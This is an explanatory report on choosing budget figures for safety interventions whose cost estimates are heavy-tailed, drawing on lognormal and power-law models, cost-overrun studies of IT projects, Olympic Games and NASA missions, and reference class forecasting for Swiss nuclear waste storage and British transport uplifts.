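# Deciding under heavy-tailed cost estimates for safety interventions

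## What a heavy-tailed cost estimate is

For most public projects, the final cost may be a tenth or a third higher than the estimate. The cost of some safety measures is far more uncertain. Protecting an electricity grid against a rare solar storm, or running an alignment programme (funded research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), might cost millions or billions of dollars, with a small chance of costing far more. Statisticians call such an estimate heavy-tailed, which means that very large values are far more likely than under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a few extreme cases make up much of the total.

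A planner with an estimate like this has to decide whether to fund the measure and how much to budget for it. The usual candidates for the budget figure are the median, the mean and an upper percentile such as the 80th. On an ordinary project these lie within about ten percent of one another, so the choice matters little. Under a heavy tail they can differ fifty-fold, and the mean can even exceed the 80th percentile.

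### From a single figure to a curve

A single cost figure doesn't show how likely it is to be enough. ICEAA's *Implementing GAO Best Practices* (2025), a set of slides from the International Cost Estimating and Analysis Association, calls a point estimate on its own meaningless. A planner needs a distribution, which is the range of possible costs with a probability attached to each part of it. Cost analysts usually draw it as an S-curve, a graph that shows how likely each sum of money is to be enough. The curve starts near zero on the left, climbs through the middle of the range and flattens as it nears 100 percent.

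The estimators of a hypothetical safety measure think its cost is as likely to be above $1 billion as below it. They are 90 percent sure that it lies between $100 million and $10 billion, with the remaining 10 percent split evenly above and below that range. On the S-curve, $100 million therefore has a 5 percent chance of being enough, $1 billion a 50 percent chance and $10 billion a 95 percent chance. The $1 billion is the median, or P50, and the $10 billion is the 95th percentile, or P95. Likewise, P80 is the sum that has an 80 percent chance of covering the cost. The mean, or expected cost, is the average of all the possible costs, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can read it off one point of the curve, because it depends on how expensive the expensive cases are as well as how likely they are.

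Estimators have to assume a shape for the rest of the curve. The most common choice for costs with a long upper end is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a normal curve. Errors then multiply instead of adding, so a bill of at least ten times the median is exactly as likely as a bill of at most a tenth of it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a guide to cost estimating. The guide's appendix, *Common Probability Distributions*, lists the lognormal among the five shapes that estimators use most and describes it as leaning towards higher cost with no upper limit. An analysis of cost growth on American defence programmes in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* (2025) also recommends the lognormal for anyone who wants to use one distribution throughout.

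The working is short. Measure cost in billions of dollars, and let μ and σ be the mean and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. The median of a lognormal is e^μ, so a median of 1 makes μ zero. On a normal curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and here it has to fall at ln(10), so

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 2.303 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The other figures come from two standard formulas, which Smart (2012), in *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk*, sets out for cost analysts. A percentile is e^(μ + zσ), where z is the number of standard deviations that the percentile lies above the centre of a normal curve (0.842 for the 80th). The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Hence

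P80 = e^(0.842 × 1.40) ≈ 3.25, or about $3.25 billion

mean = e^(1.40² / 2) ≈ 2.66, or about $2.7 billion

The mean is more than two and a half times the median because of the upper end of the range. Costs above $10 billion have a 5 percent chance of occurring but account for about 40 percent of the mean.

Now suppose the estimators are less certain. They keep the median at $1 billion but widen the 90 percent interval from a factor of 10 each way to a factor of 100, so it runs from $10 million to $100 billion. That doubles σ to 2.80.

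| | Factor of 10 each way | Factor of 100 each way |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent interval | $100 million to $10 billion | $10 million to $100 billion |
| σ | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Median (P50) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| P80 | $3.25 billion | $10.6 billion |
| P95 | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Mean | $2.7 billion | $50 billion |
| Percentile at which the mean falls | 76th | 92nd |

P80 has roughly tripled, while the mean has grown nineteenfold. The mean was a little below P80 and is now almost five times P80. Nearly 90 percent of the new mean comes from the 5 percent of cases that cost more than $100 billion.

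### Where the mean falls

For a lognormal cost, σ alone determines the percentile at which the mean falls. The cost is below its mean when its logarithm is less than μ + σ²/2. Since the logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, that point is σ/2 standard deviations above the centre of its normal curve. The mean therefore falls at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. With σ at 1.40, that is Φ(0.70), the 76th percentile; with σ at 2.80, it is Φ(1.40), the 92nd. The mean passes P80 once σ/2 exceeds 0.842, or σ exceeds about 1.68. At that point, the estimators' 90 percent range extends a factor of about 16 on either side of the median.

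Ordinary projects are far from that point. GAO's *Cost Contingency*, another part of the same guide, says the mean tends to fall between the 55th and 65th percentiles. If the costs are lognormal, this corresponds to a σ between about 0.25 and 0.77, or a 90 percent interval that reaches a factor of between 1.5 and 3.6 each way. In that range P80 is always above the mean, so it is the more cautious budget. GAO assumes this order when it calls budgeting to the mean common practice and suggests 70 or 80 percent confidence for high-risk programmes. But for a measure with a 90 percent interval of a factor of 100 each way, moving from the mean to P80 to be cautious would cut the budget from $50 billion to $10.6 billion.

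The worked example in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* illustrates how narrow the range of an ordinary estimate is. A programme buys 32 unmanned aircraft. Estimators give each component a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost; for the software of one aircraft these are $32.3 million, $35.5 million and $52.5 million. The most likely costs add up to $77 million an aircraft, or $2.47 billion for all 32. A computer then draws a random cost for every component from its range, adds up the draws and repeats this thousands of times. The sorted totals form the S-curve. The $2.47 billion has only about a 15 percent chance of being enough, because most of the component ranges stretch further up than down. Even so, P80 is $2.79 billion, only 7 percent above the median of $2.61 billion. In the invented safety measure, P80 is more than three times the median, even with the narrower of its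 two intervals.

The "most likely" figure also falls further short as the tail gets heavier. The peak of a lognormal curve is at e^(μ − σ²), which for the safety measure is about $140 million, and that sum has an 8 percent chance of covering the cost. An estimator who honestly reports the most likely value is reporting a seventh of the median and about a nineteenth of the mean.

Percentiles can also mislead by making a riskier project look cheaper, which Smart calls the lognormal paradox. If two lognormal costs have the same mean, the one with the wider spread has the lower median, and it stays lower up to some higher percentile where the two curves cross. Smart shows that the crossing lies at the average of the two σ values, measured in standard deviations, and can be arbitrarily close to the 100th percentile. For two fairly ordinary projects, with standard deviations of 10 percent and 55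 percent of the mean, the curves cross at the 62nd percentile. The effect is much larger for heavy tails. If the safety measure kept its mean of $2.7 billion while its interval widened from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, its median would fall to about $53 million and its P80 would fall from $3.25 billion to about $560 million. The riskier version would look cheaper at every percentile up to the 98th.

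For budgets set at or below about the 80th percentile, Smart proposes modeling the cost with a normal curve, which at least gives a larger budget when the spread grows. This is workable for a project with a modest spread but not for this safety measure, because a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put a probability of about one third on a cost below zero. Smart is uneasy with the remedy too, and suggests that the normal curve's better performance may be a sign that setting budgets at the 60th or 70th percentile is itself a mistake.

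All these figures depend on the interval, which is a judgement. The ICEAA slides distinguish risk, where the odds are known, as with two dice, from uncertainty, where they are not, and place cost estimating closer to uncertainty. Intervals set by judgement tend to be too narrow. GAO notes that the ranges experts give have covered only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes. In ICEAA's *Enhancing Risk Calibration* (2018), an estimator describes a programme whose final budget exceeded the 95th percentile of the first four S-curves the team drew. An S-curve fitted to past cost growth would have put that budget at about the 80th percentile.

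This kind of overconfidence shifts the estimate for an ordinary project by a few percentiles, but for a heavy-tailed one it can outweigh everything else. Suppose the estimators' 90 percent range, $100 million to $10 billion, really covers only 80 percent of outcomes. Then σ is 1.80 and the mean is $5.0 billion instead of $2.7 billion, which puts it above P80, now $4.5 billion. If the range covers only 60 percent, the mean is about $42 billion. In both cases the median and the two ends of the estimators' range stay the same.

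### Power-law tails

A lognormal always has a finite mean, however wide its spread. There are heavier shapes for which this is not so, and the most important is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Above some minimum cost x_min, it gives the probability of exceeding a cost x as

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Doubling the cost always divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^a. Real data seldom follow this rule over their whole range, so the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines a Pareto tail by the behaviour of very large values only and lets the rest of the distribution take any shape. Every distribution with a Pareto tail is heavy-tailed, but the reverse does not hold. The lognormal is also heavy-tailed, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out, although its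 mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

The difference is easy to miss in the part of the curve that estimators usually think about. For the first version of the safety measure, a Pareto tail could replace the upper half of the lognormal distribution and still pass through the same two points, a 50 percent chance of exceeding $1 billion and a 5 percent chance of exceeding $10 billion. The tail index is exactly 1, because the probability falls tenfold as the cost rises tenfold. P80 is now $2.5 billion, somewhat less than under the lognormal. But the chance that the cost exceeds $100 billion is one in 200, compared with about one in 2,000 under the lognormal.

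The mean of the Pareto version is infinite because the tail contains infinitely many tenfold slices ($1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on), and each adds the same amount to the mean, about $1.15 billion. The amounts are equal because costs in each slice are ten times those in the one before and a tenth as likely. With an index above 1, the probabilities fall faster than the costs rise, so each slice adds less than the last, and the sum is finite (for a pure Pareto distribution, a × x_min / (a − 1)). The variance depends on the squares of the costs, which grow a hundredfold from slice to slice, so it is finite only when the index is above 2. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state the general rule that the nth moment of a Pareto distribution is infinite exactly when the tail index is n or less. The mean is the first moment, and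 the variance depends on the second.

No project can cost an infinite sum, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, and because cutting off the tail to force a finite mean can give unstable or misleading answers. For the safety measure, the Pareto version has a mean of about $3.0 billion if the bill can never exceed $100 billion, $4.2 billion with a ceiling of $1 trillion, and $5.3 billion with a ceiling of $10 trillion. The mean therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the part of the estimate that people know least about. Averages taken from records of finished work can be unstable too. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that the average of any real sample is finite, but when the underlying mean is infinite, that average varies widely between samples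 and doesn't help predict the next one. The median is well defined at every tail index.

Data rarely show which shape is right. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the source of the standard fitting method, argues that researchers can usually show only that observations are consistent with a power law and, with luck, rule out some alternative distribution. A planner may therefore have two curves that match at every observed percentile, even though one has a mean of $2.7 billion and the other has no finite mean.

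Anyone who reads this literature also has to watch which exponent a paper reports. The tail index describes how fast the probability of exceeding x falls. Clauset and colleagues work instead with the density, the height of the probability curve at x, which for a power law falls as x to the power −(a + 1). Their exponent is therefore the tail index plus one, and the thresholds move up with it: the mean is infinite when the density exponent is 2 or less, the variance when it is 3 or less. Both conventions use the Greek letter alpha. So Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, report an alpha of 2.3, which is a tail index of 1.3, while Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, a study of the Olympic Games by three of the same researchers, report alphas of 1.2 to 1.7 that are tail indices already. Set side by side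 without conversion, the figures make IT projects look much tamer than the Olympics, with a finite variance. After conversion the IT figure falls inside the Olympic range, and in both cases the mean is finite and the variance is not. (The abstract of the Olympics paper speaks of an infinite mean, which its own fitted values do not support.)

### Funding, authorising and releasing

Much of the argument over which number to use comes from treating three decisions as one: whether to fund the measure, how much money to authorise for it (the most it may receive without a new decision), and how much of that to release to the manager who runs it.

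Deciding whether to fund an intervention means comparing its costs with its benefits, and the conventional measure of cost for that comparison is the mean. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the British guidance on costing transport schemes, requires the expected value in a scheme's economic case and warns that the estimates in the financial case may well differ in substance. The two cases may also count different things. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's appraisal manual, tells officials to keep social costs separate from costs to the public purse. For example, construction work that disrupts local shops imposes a cost on society that appears in no department's budget.

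A percentile can mislead badly here. Suppose the safety measure would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and whoever starts it must pay the full cost, however high. With the wider interval, the mean cost is $50 billion, so the measure loses $30 billion on average. It still looks like a bargain at P80, because there is an 80 percent chance that it costs less than $10.6 billion. Critics of expected value dispute whether a mean that depends so heavily on one case in twenty should decide the matter, but they need an argument beyond the percentile itself for setting the mean aside.

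How much to authorise depends on the consequences of running short, so a percentile is a natural tool for setting the amount. GAO defines the contingency a programme needs as the gap between its point estimate and the cost at the confidence level decision-makers choose. It declines to name a correct level, since that depends on how much risk the agency will accept. The mean has no special standing in this decision. If an authority set aside $50 billion for the safety measure because that is its expected cost, there would be a 92 percent chance that the sum was more than the work needs, and an even chance that it was at least fifty times what the work needs.

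An authority may set aside the P80 amount but release only the median to the manager, who must come back and explain before spending the rest. Norway's government and NASA both use versions of this arrangement. For the safety measure with the narrower interval, the manager would receive $1 billion and the authority would hold another $2.25 billion. The decision to fund the measure would depend on whether its benefits exceed $2.7 billion, not on either of those amounts.

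## How heavy the tails of real projects are

An estimator choosing between a lognormal and a power law can compare the actual costs of finished projects with their estimates. Researchers usually record this as an overrun ratio, the actual cost divided by the estimated cost. The ratios have a long upper tail in all the main datasets, but its length varies greatly between kinds of project. For IT projects, the same research group has published opposite conclusions on whether the ratio has a finite mean.

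### IT projects

The largest of these records comes from the 2022 study of IT overruns by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who gathered data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies, through the 29 organisations that agreed to share their files out of 367 approached. The rest came from US federal agencies through freedom-of-information requests. The team could compare an estimate with a final cost for 4,677 projects.

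The median ratio of final cost to budget was 1.0, and underruns were about as common as overruns, but the mean was 1.8. The highest ratio, 280, came from a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Spending was also concentrated, with one project accounting for $8.7 billion of the $56.5 billion total.

To fit the tail, the team followed the procedure of Clauset and colleagues. For the n projects above a cut-off x_min, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index is

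a = n / [ln(x_1 / x_min) + … + ln(x_n / x_min)]

with a standard error of about a/√n. A few very large ratios raise the sum and so lower the index. The team first set the cut-off at a ratio of 1, which gave a density exponent of 3.2. They then tried every possible cut-off and kept the one at which the fitted curve lay closest to the data. That was a ratio of 2.0, where the exponent fell to 2.3, a tail index of 1.3. When they repeated the procedure on 5,000 resampled versions of the data, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.20. Two goodness-of-fit tests gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so the data are compatible with a power law.

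The team counts 495 projects in this tail and describes them as 26.5 percent of the observations, without saying what the total is. They are 10.6 percent of the 4,677 projects. A share of 26.5 percent implies a total of about 1,870, which is probably the number of projects that overran. The first fit supports this reading, since an exponent of 3.2 above a ratio of 1 would put 22 percent of the overrunning projects above a ratio of 2. The chance that an IT project costs at least twice its estimate is therefore about one in nine, not one in four. If the fitted curve is right, these projects cost 8.7 times their estimates on average and account for about half of the mean ratio across all projects.

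A likelihood-ratio test favoured the power law over the lognormal (p < 0.001). However, the team ran it on all ratios above 1, where most overruns are modest, so the test doesn't compare the two distributions in the tail. They also fitted a lognormal to only the ratios above 10, and it failed both goodness-of-fit tests (p = 0.02 and 0.03). This is better evidence about the tail, although only about a hundred projects have ratios that high.

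More projects have ratios above 10 than the fitted power law predicts, so raising the cut-off lowers the estimated index. The index is below 1 for cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8. From the estimates in that range, Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average cost overrun of IT projects does not exist, even though their main fit gives a finite mean.

They trace the tail to links between components, because when one part of a system runs into trouble, the parts that depend on it also need rework. To test this, they simulated a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no links, most of the others had one to five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units, and the same overrun spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. The total costs were compatible with a power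 law with a tail index of 1.5.

The simulation shows that links can turn a single overrun into a heavy tail, but it is weak evidence that they did so in the real projects. Its 280-unit maximum came from the data it was meant to explain, and its power law begins at a ratio of 28.7, about 14 times as high as where the real one begins. The model also cannot produce an infinite mean, because no simulated project can cost more than about 280 times its estimate.

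### Other kinds of project

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared IT with 22 other project types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. IT was the only type with a tail index of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean. They also found that a project type's risk depends more on its tail than on its median.

The researchers reviewed four existing explanations for IT's record: the field is immature, its products are intangible, its goals are often ambiguous, and the people affected resist the change. Their data neither proved nor contradicted any of these. They suggested two more explanations, bespoke design and hasty decisions, and recommended modular design and slower planning as remedies. Modular design would also cut the links through which overruns spread in the 2022 simulation. A safety measure that nobody has built before is bespoke almost by definition, so if bespoke design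 does help explain IT's record, the measure's cost belongs nearer the IT end of the range.

The Olympic Games have the highest average overrun of any large project type that Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared in their Olympic study. They measured sports-related costs, adjusted for inflation, against the estimate in the host city's bid, and found usable figures for 19 of the 30 Games held from 1960 to 2016. All 19 overran, by 172 percent on average and 118 percent at the median. Six cost more than three times their estimate, and Montreal in 1976 cost more than eight times. The average overrun was 20 percent for roads, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, 45 percent for rail, 90 percent for dams and 107 percent for major IT projects. The fixed opening date may be part of the reason the Games overrun by more. Organisers who fall behind can't take longer, so they spend more, and the host has already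 guaranteed to pay.

With so few Games, the estimated tail index depends on the fitting method. A Pareto distribution fitted to all 19 has an index of 1.2, but one fitted only to ratios of about 1.5 and above has an index of 1.7. The second estimate uses 16 Games, so its standard error is about 0.43 and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.6. That interval includes some indices that imply an infinite mean and others that imply a finite variance. Neither power law fitted significantly better than a lognormal. The choice among these models still affects the expected overrun, which the researchers estimate at between 172 and 746 percent.

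Spacecraft costs have much thinner tails. Smart plotted the cost growth of recent NASA missions, using data from a 2003 study, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. This gave a tail index of 3.07, so both the mean and the variance are finite. Clauset and colleagues consider this kind of regression unreliable, so the index is only a rough estimate. About 2 percent of the missions grew by more than 180 percent. The power law predicts 3.1 percent, the lognormal 1.0 percent and the normal curve 0.1 percent, so the first two are off by about one percentage point in opposite directions. Smart prefers the power law for extreme growth but finds that it poorly describes the middle of the distribution, where agencies usually set budgets.

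| Record | Tail index | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT, 2022 study, ratios above 2 | 1.3 | finite | infinite |
| IT, 2022 study, cut-offs from 7.1 to 18.8 | below 1 | infinite | infinite |
| IT, comparison of 23 types | 1 or less | infinite | infinite |
| Olympic Games | 1.2 to 1.7 | finite | infinite |
| NASA missions | 3.1 | finite | finite |

Knowing how often costs double is not enough to compare the risks of NASA missions and IT projects. The fitted curves give a NASA mission a 9 percent chance of doubling its cost and an IT project an 11 percent chance. But the chance of a tenfold overrun is about 0.06 percent for NASA and 1.3 percent for IT, some twenty times higher. The 0.06 percent figure extrapolates well beyond the NASA data, which stop short of a threefold overrun.

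### Whether the mean exists

The two IT results conflict when both use the same convention. Under the main 2022 fit an expected overrun exists, but under the later comparison it does not. The Olympic study also lists IT at 0.9, a figure from work then in progress.

The choice of cut-off could explain a gap this large. Chen and Wang say the usual practice is to plot the estimated index against the cut-off and look for a stretch where it stays level, typically somewhere in the top 1 to 5 percent of the data. In their example, the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles at about 0.85. The IT estimate keeps falling as the cut-off rises, from 2.2 at a cut-off of 1 to 1.3 at a cut-off of 2, and is below 1 from a cut-off of 7.1. According to the fitted curve, the top 5 percent of IT projects start at a ratio of about 3.6 and the top 1 percent at about 12, so the estimate crosses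 1 within the range where the usual practice looks for a level stretch.

Few projects lie that far out. The fitted curve implies about 95 above a ratio of 7.1 and 27 above 18.8, though there may be somewhat more because the real tail is fatter there. With 27 projects, an index near 1 has a standard error of about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.9 is no evidence that the true value is below 1. An index below 1 over one stretch of the tail also doesn't imply an infinite mean, which requires the tail to stay that heavy however far out one goes. The team tried cut-offs up to 45 but reports an index below 1 only between 7.1 and 18.8.

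Fitting a curve to a small sample can easily produce an infinite mean. *Predicting the Likelihood of Cost Overruns in Tunnel Projects in Australia* (Adams, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 tunnels with a mean overrun of 46.6 percent, a median of 13.2 percent and a maximum of 327 percent. The best-fitting curve for all 27 has a tail index of about 0.53, which implies an infinite mean and roughly a 6 percent chance of an overrun above 1,000 percent. Adams, Reddy and colleagues also split the tunnels at a contract value of 1 billion Australian dollars. A thin-tailed gamma distribution fitted the 15 larger ones best, and the curve for the 12 smaller ones had an index of about 1.5. Both distributions have finite means, and so would any mixture of them, which contradicts the fit for all 27 tunnels.

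The lognormal remains a plausible alternative to the power law in most datasets. *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), a blog post by Cosma Shalizi, one of the three inventors of the fitting procedure, describes their tests on 24 quantities that other researchers had called power laws. The three rejected the power law in seven cases and could rule out the lognormal in only one. The evidence for a power law is stronger in the IT data than in most of these cases. Under a lognormal, the estimated index would rise with the cut-off, because the tail keeps getting thinner, but in the IT data it falls over most of the range. That is hard to reconcile with a single lognormal, although a mixture of ordinary projects and a few badly misjudged ones could produce the same pattern. The team looked for such a mixture by splitting the projects by size, type and source, and found no significant difference between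 the tails.

The upper limit on real costs is easy to miss in past data. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a quantity with a very high limit looks just like one with no limit in any realistic sample. They propose a transformation that moves the limit to infinity. An analyst fits the tail of the transformed data and converts the result back into a finite mean, which still depends on the chosen limit, as it did for the safety measure. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model, even though the paper builds on such models.

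The IT record omits cancelled projects because organisations seldom track what they finally cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reason that including them would make the record look worse. That is probably right for the share of projects in trouble, but the effect on the far tail is less clear. Cancellation is one way an organisation stops a cost from reaching fifty times its estimate, so many cancelled projects would enter the record as moderate sums spent for nothing. We don't know what they would have cost to finish.

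The evidence for an infinite mean is therefore weak, but even an index of 1.3 makes sample averages unreliable. Halving the error of a sample average takes four times as many projects when the variance is finite, but about twenty times as many when the index is 1.3. Consistent with this, the group's own average cost overruns for IT differ, at 107 percent for major projects in the Olympic comparison and 80 percent in the 2022 study.

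### Samples and baselines

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, object to the records themselves. They criticize a 2002 study in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors examined 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The group's later transport datasets extend that study. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui at length, including their view that the sample is unrepresentative and the baseline ambiguous. The 2002 study measured overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, but no international standard determines how detailed that estimate must be, so one government may make the decision after far less design work than another. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think this exaggerates overruns. They cite an analysis of Australian transport projects by the Grattan Institute,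 a think tank, in which only 34 percent went over budget, compared with 86 percent in the 2002 study.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging contractors, but judging whether decision-makers knew what they were agreeing to requires the estimate they saw when they agreed. A planner deciding whether to fund a safety measure is in the same position as those decision-makers, so the reply succeeds on this point.

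The choice of baseline also affects the tail less than the average. If every contract price were 30 percent above the earlier estimate, measuring from the contract price would divide every ratio by 1.3 and leave a power law's index unchanged. Love's own earlier work is consistent with a heavy tail. Adams and colleagues report that Love and others found that the Fréchet distribution best fit data from 276 Australian engineering projects, and Chen and Wang classify the Fréchet as a power law.

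The reply is also persuasive about the Grattan figures. The institute's analysts removed 56 of 542 projects as outliers because their overruns exceeded the highest in a smaller sample of 51 projects, for which the analysts had collected the data by hand. Without those 56 projects, the data can't be used to estimate the tail. Early costs were missing for 68 percent of projects, and the analysts assumed that these had no early overrun. In the smaller sample, 65 percent of projects overran and the average overrun was 52 percent, well above the 28 percent in the 2002 study.

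Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede the criticism about representativeness and say they had made it themselves in 2002. They argue that the bias makes overruns look smaller than they are, because well-managed projects are more likely to keep good data and their managers are more willing to share it. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the size of the bias. They add that sources often insist on confidentiality, which prevents outsiders from checking individual projects.

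Confidentiality does little harm to an average over hundreds of roads. It is a bigger problem for a tail index that depends on between 30 and 100 projects, because readers can't check whether a very high ratio comes from a true overrun, a recording error or a change in what the client wanted. For example, a $1,500 customisation that ends up costing $425,000 may well have become a different job.

The IT estimates came from final business cases. They usually gave the most likely cost and included little contingency, at most 15 percent. Such estimates tend to be too low, as in GAO's aircraft example, so some of the recorded overrun would appear even if every estimator had been honest and well calibrated.

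### Measures that have never been built

An overrun ratio describes the error in an estimate, so it carries over to a new project only if that project was estimated in a similar way. The organisations in the IT record had reached a final business case, so they had largely settled what they wanted to build. A safety measure without precedent may have only a rough early estimate, and the error at that stage is likely to be larger. If nobody knows whether a measure would cost $100 million or $10 billion, there is also no agreed estimate to multiply by the ratio.

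The IT projects are also weak evidence about programmes estimated at a billion dollars or more, because they were much smaller. Half had estimates below about $0.7 million, and none had an estimate above $594 million. The team found similar tails in the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the record, but even the largest third contains no project that big. The workflow project is therefore no basis for inferring that a $1 billion measure might cost $280 billion.

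The records are more useful as a check on the spread that estimators assume. The hypothetical safety measure had a median of $1 billion and, with the narrower of its two intervals, a 31 percent chance of costing more than $2 billion and a 5 percent chance of costing more than $10 billion. If the $1 billion were an estimate as reliable as those in the IT record, the chances would be about 11 percent and 1.3 percent. The estimators of the safety measure are allowing for much more uncertainty than overruns on finished IT projects would justify, which is reasonable if they don't yet know what they would be building. The probabilities are similar only far out in the tail, where the chance of exceeding $100 billion is about one in 2,000 for the safety measure and one in 1,500 on the IT curve. That part of the IT curve is based on only a handful of projects.

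## Forecasting from past projects

In reference class forecasting, a planner predicts the cost of a new project from the records of similar finished projects (the reference class). The planner finds how far those projects exceeded their estimates and adds a matching percentage, the uplift, to the new estimate.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that planners pay too little attention to how similar efforts turned out. Kahneman used "inside view" for a forecast built from the details of the plan and "outside view" for one built from the results of comparable cases. Planners who take the inside view price each task and allow for the problems they can think of. Planners who take the outside view also allow for problems nobody thought of, because such problems raised the cost of past projects too. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier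 and colleagues, 2025) says planners first used the method in 2004, for a mass transit project in Scotland.

### The Swiss repository

Every five years, the operators of Switzerland's five nuclear reactors must estimate what it will cost to dismantle them and dispose of the waste. The authorities use the estimate to set the operators' payments into state-controlled funds. Nobody will know the true cost until decades after the last reactor has closed. By then the owners will probably no longer exist in their present form, so taxpayers will have to cover any shortfall.

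In the 2016 estimate, the two planned waste repositories had a base cost of 8.23 billion Swiss francs (CHF). The operators added a contingency of 23 percent to this base. The federal energy ministry instead added about 50 percent, which gave the official estimate of CHF 12.4 billion. The Swiss Energy Foundation wanted a surcharge of 100 percent and commissioned an outside forecast from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Budzier and Flyvbjerg direct. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues made the forecast in three steps (*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, 2018).

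They first chose the reference class. They looked into 87 waste facilities but had cost-overrun data for only 22, half of them for high-level waste and half for low- and intermediate-level waste. They then considered adding 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the overruns of the waste facilities and the power plants, so the team pooled them into a class of 216 projects. They left out the mines, which had significantly lower overruns than the pooled nuclear projects.

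Next, they sorted the 216 overruns from smallest to largest. The overruns ranged from −30 percent to 1,900 percent, with a median of 67 percent and a mean of 134 percent. Of the projects, 96 percent cost more than their estimates.

Finally, they read off the uplifts. If F(r) is the share of past projects with an overrun ratio of r or less, the budget for a confidence level p is the base cost multiplied by the ratio at which F(r) = p. Half the projects had a ratio of 1.67 or less and 80 percent had a ratio of 3.02 or less, so

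P50 = 8.23 × 1.67 ≈ CHF 13.7 billion

P80 = 8.23 × 3.02 ≈ CHF 24.9 billion

| Confidence | Uplift | Cost of the repositories |
|---|---|---|
| P20 | 15 percent | CHF 9.5 billion |
| P50 | 67 percent | CHF 13.7 billion |
| P65 | 132 percent | CHF 19.1 billion |
| P80 | 202 percent | CHF 24.9 billion |
| P95 | 427 percent | CHF 43.4 billion |

The operators' contingency of 23 percent would have been enough for only 28 percent of the past projects. The official estimate falls just above the 45th percentile, so it is only slightly low as a median. But it is half of what 80 percent confidence would require, and well below the mean of about CHF 19.3 billion.

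The third step also allows an adjustment if hard evidence shows that the new project is clearly more or less risky than the class. Adjusting without such evidence can reintroduce optimism. Budzier and colleagues made no adjustment, although there was a case for raising the uplifts. They measured past overruns from the final decision to build, which Switzerland does not expect to take until 2031, so the 2016 estimate came about 15 years earlier in the project's life than the estimates in the class. Some of the past estimates may also have included contingency, which would make their overruns look too small. If they all included 10 percent, the chance that the operators' contingency is enough would fall from 28 to about 17 percent.

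### The British uplifts

The Department for Transport has used standard uplifts since 2004, when *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set them at the 50th and 80th percentiles. Oxford Global Projects recalculated them from a much larger dataset for the department's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

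| Uplift (percent) | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, P50 | 15 | 40 | 23 | – |
| 2004, P80 | 32 | 57 | 55 | – |
| 2020, P50 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| 2020, P80 | 47 | 60 | 62 | 50 |
| 2020, trimmed mean | 22 | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| 2020, P80 at the earliest stage | 108 | 121 | 123 | 111 |

Every row except the last applies to estimates from the full business case, just before the decision to build. For contingency, the consultants suggest P50 as the low figure, P65 as the middle and P80 as the high. For the economic case, they recommend a trimmed mean, the average of the overruns between the 5th and 95th percentiles, because a few extreme overruns would otherwise produce very large uplifts.

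Trimming makes the average more stable but removes most of what distinguishes a heavy-tailed cost from an ordinary one. The trimmed mean for IT is 42 percent, about half the untrimmed average in the 2022 IT study. Trimming would have a far larger effect on the hypothetical safety measure, cutting its mean under the wider of the two intervals from $50 billion to about $6.9 billion. This trimmed mean is below P80 and leaves out the cases that determine whether the measure is worth its cost.

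The last row is for estimates made at the first of three business-case stages. The consultants report that only the upper tail shrinks between the first stage and the last, while the median uplift stays the same. P80 falls by exactly 61 percentage points for roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT and rolling stock. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match exactly, so the early figures probably come from one common adjustment. They are weak evidence about how quickly uncertainty shrinks for any particular kind of project.

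### Whether stated percentiles can be trusted

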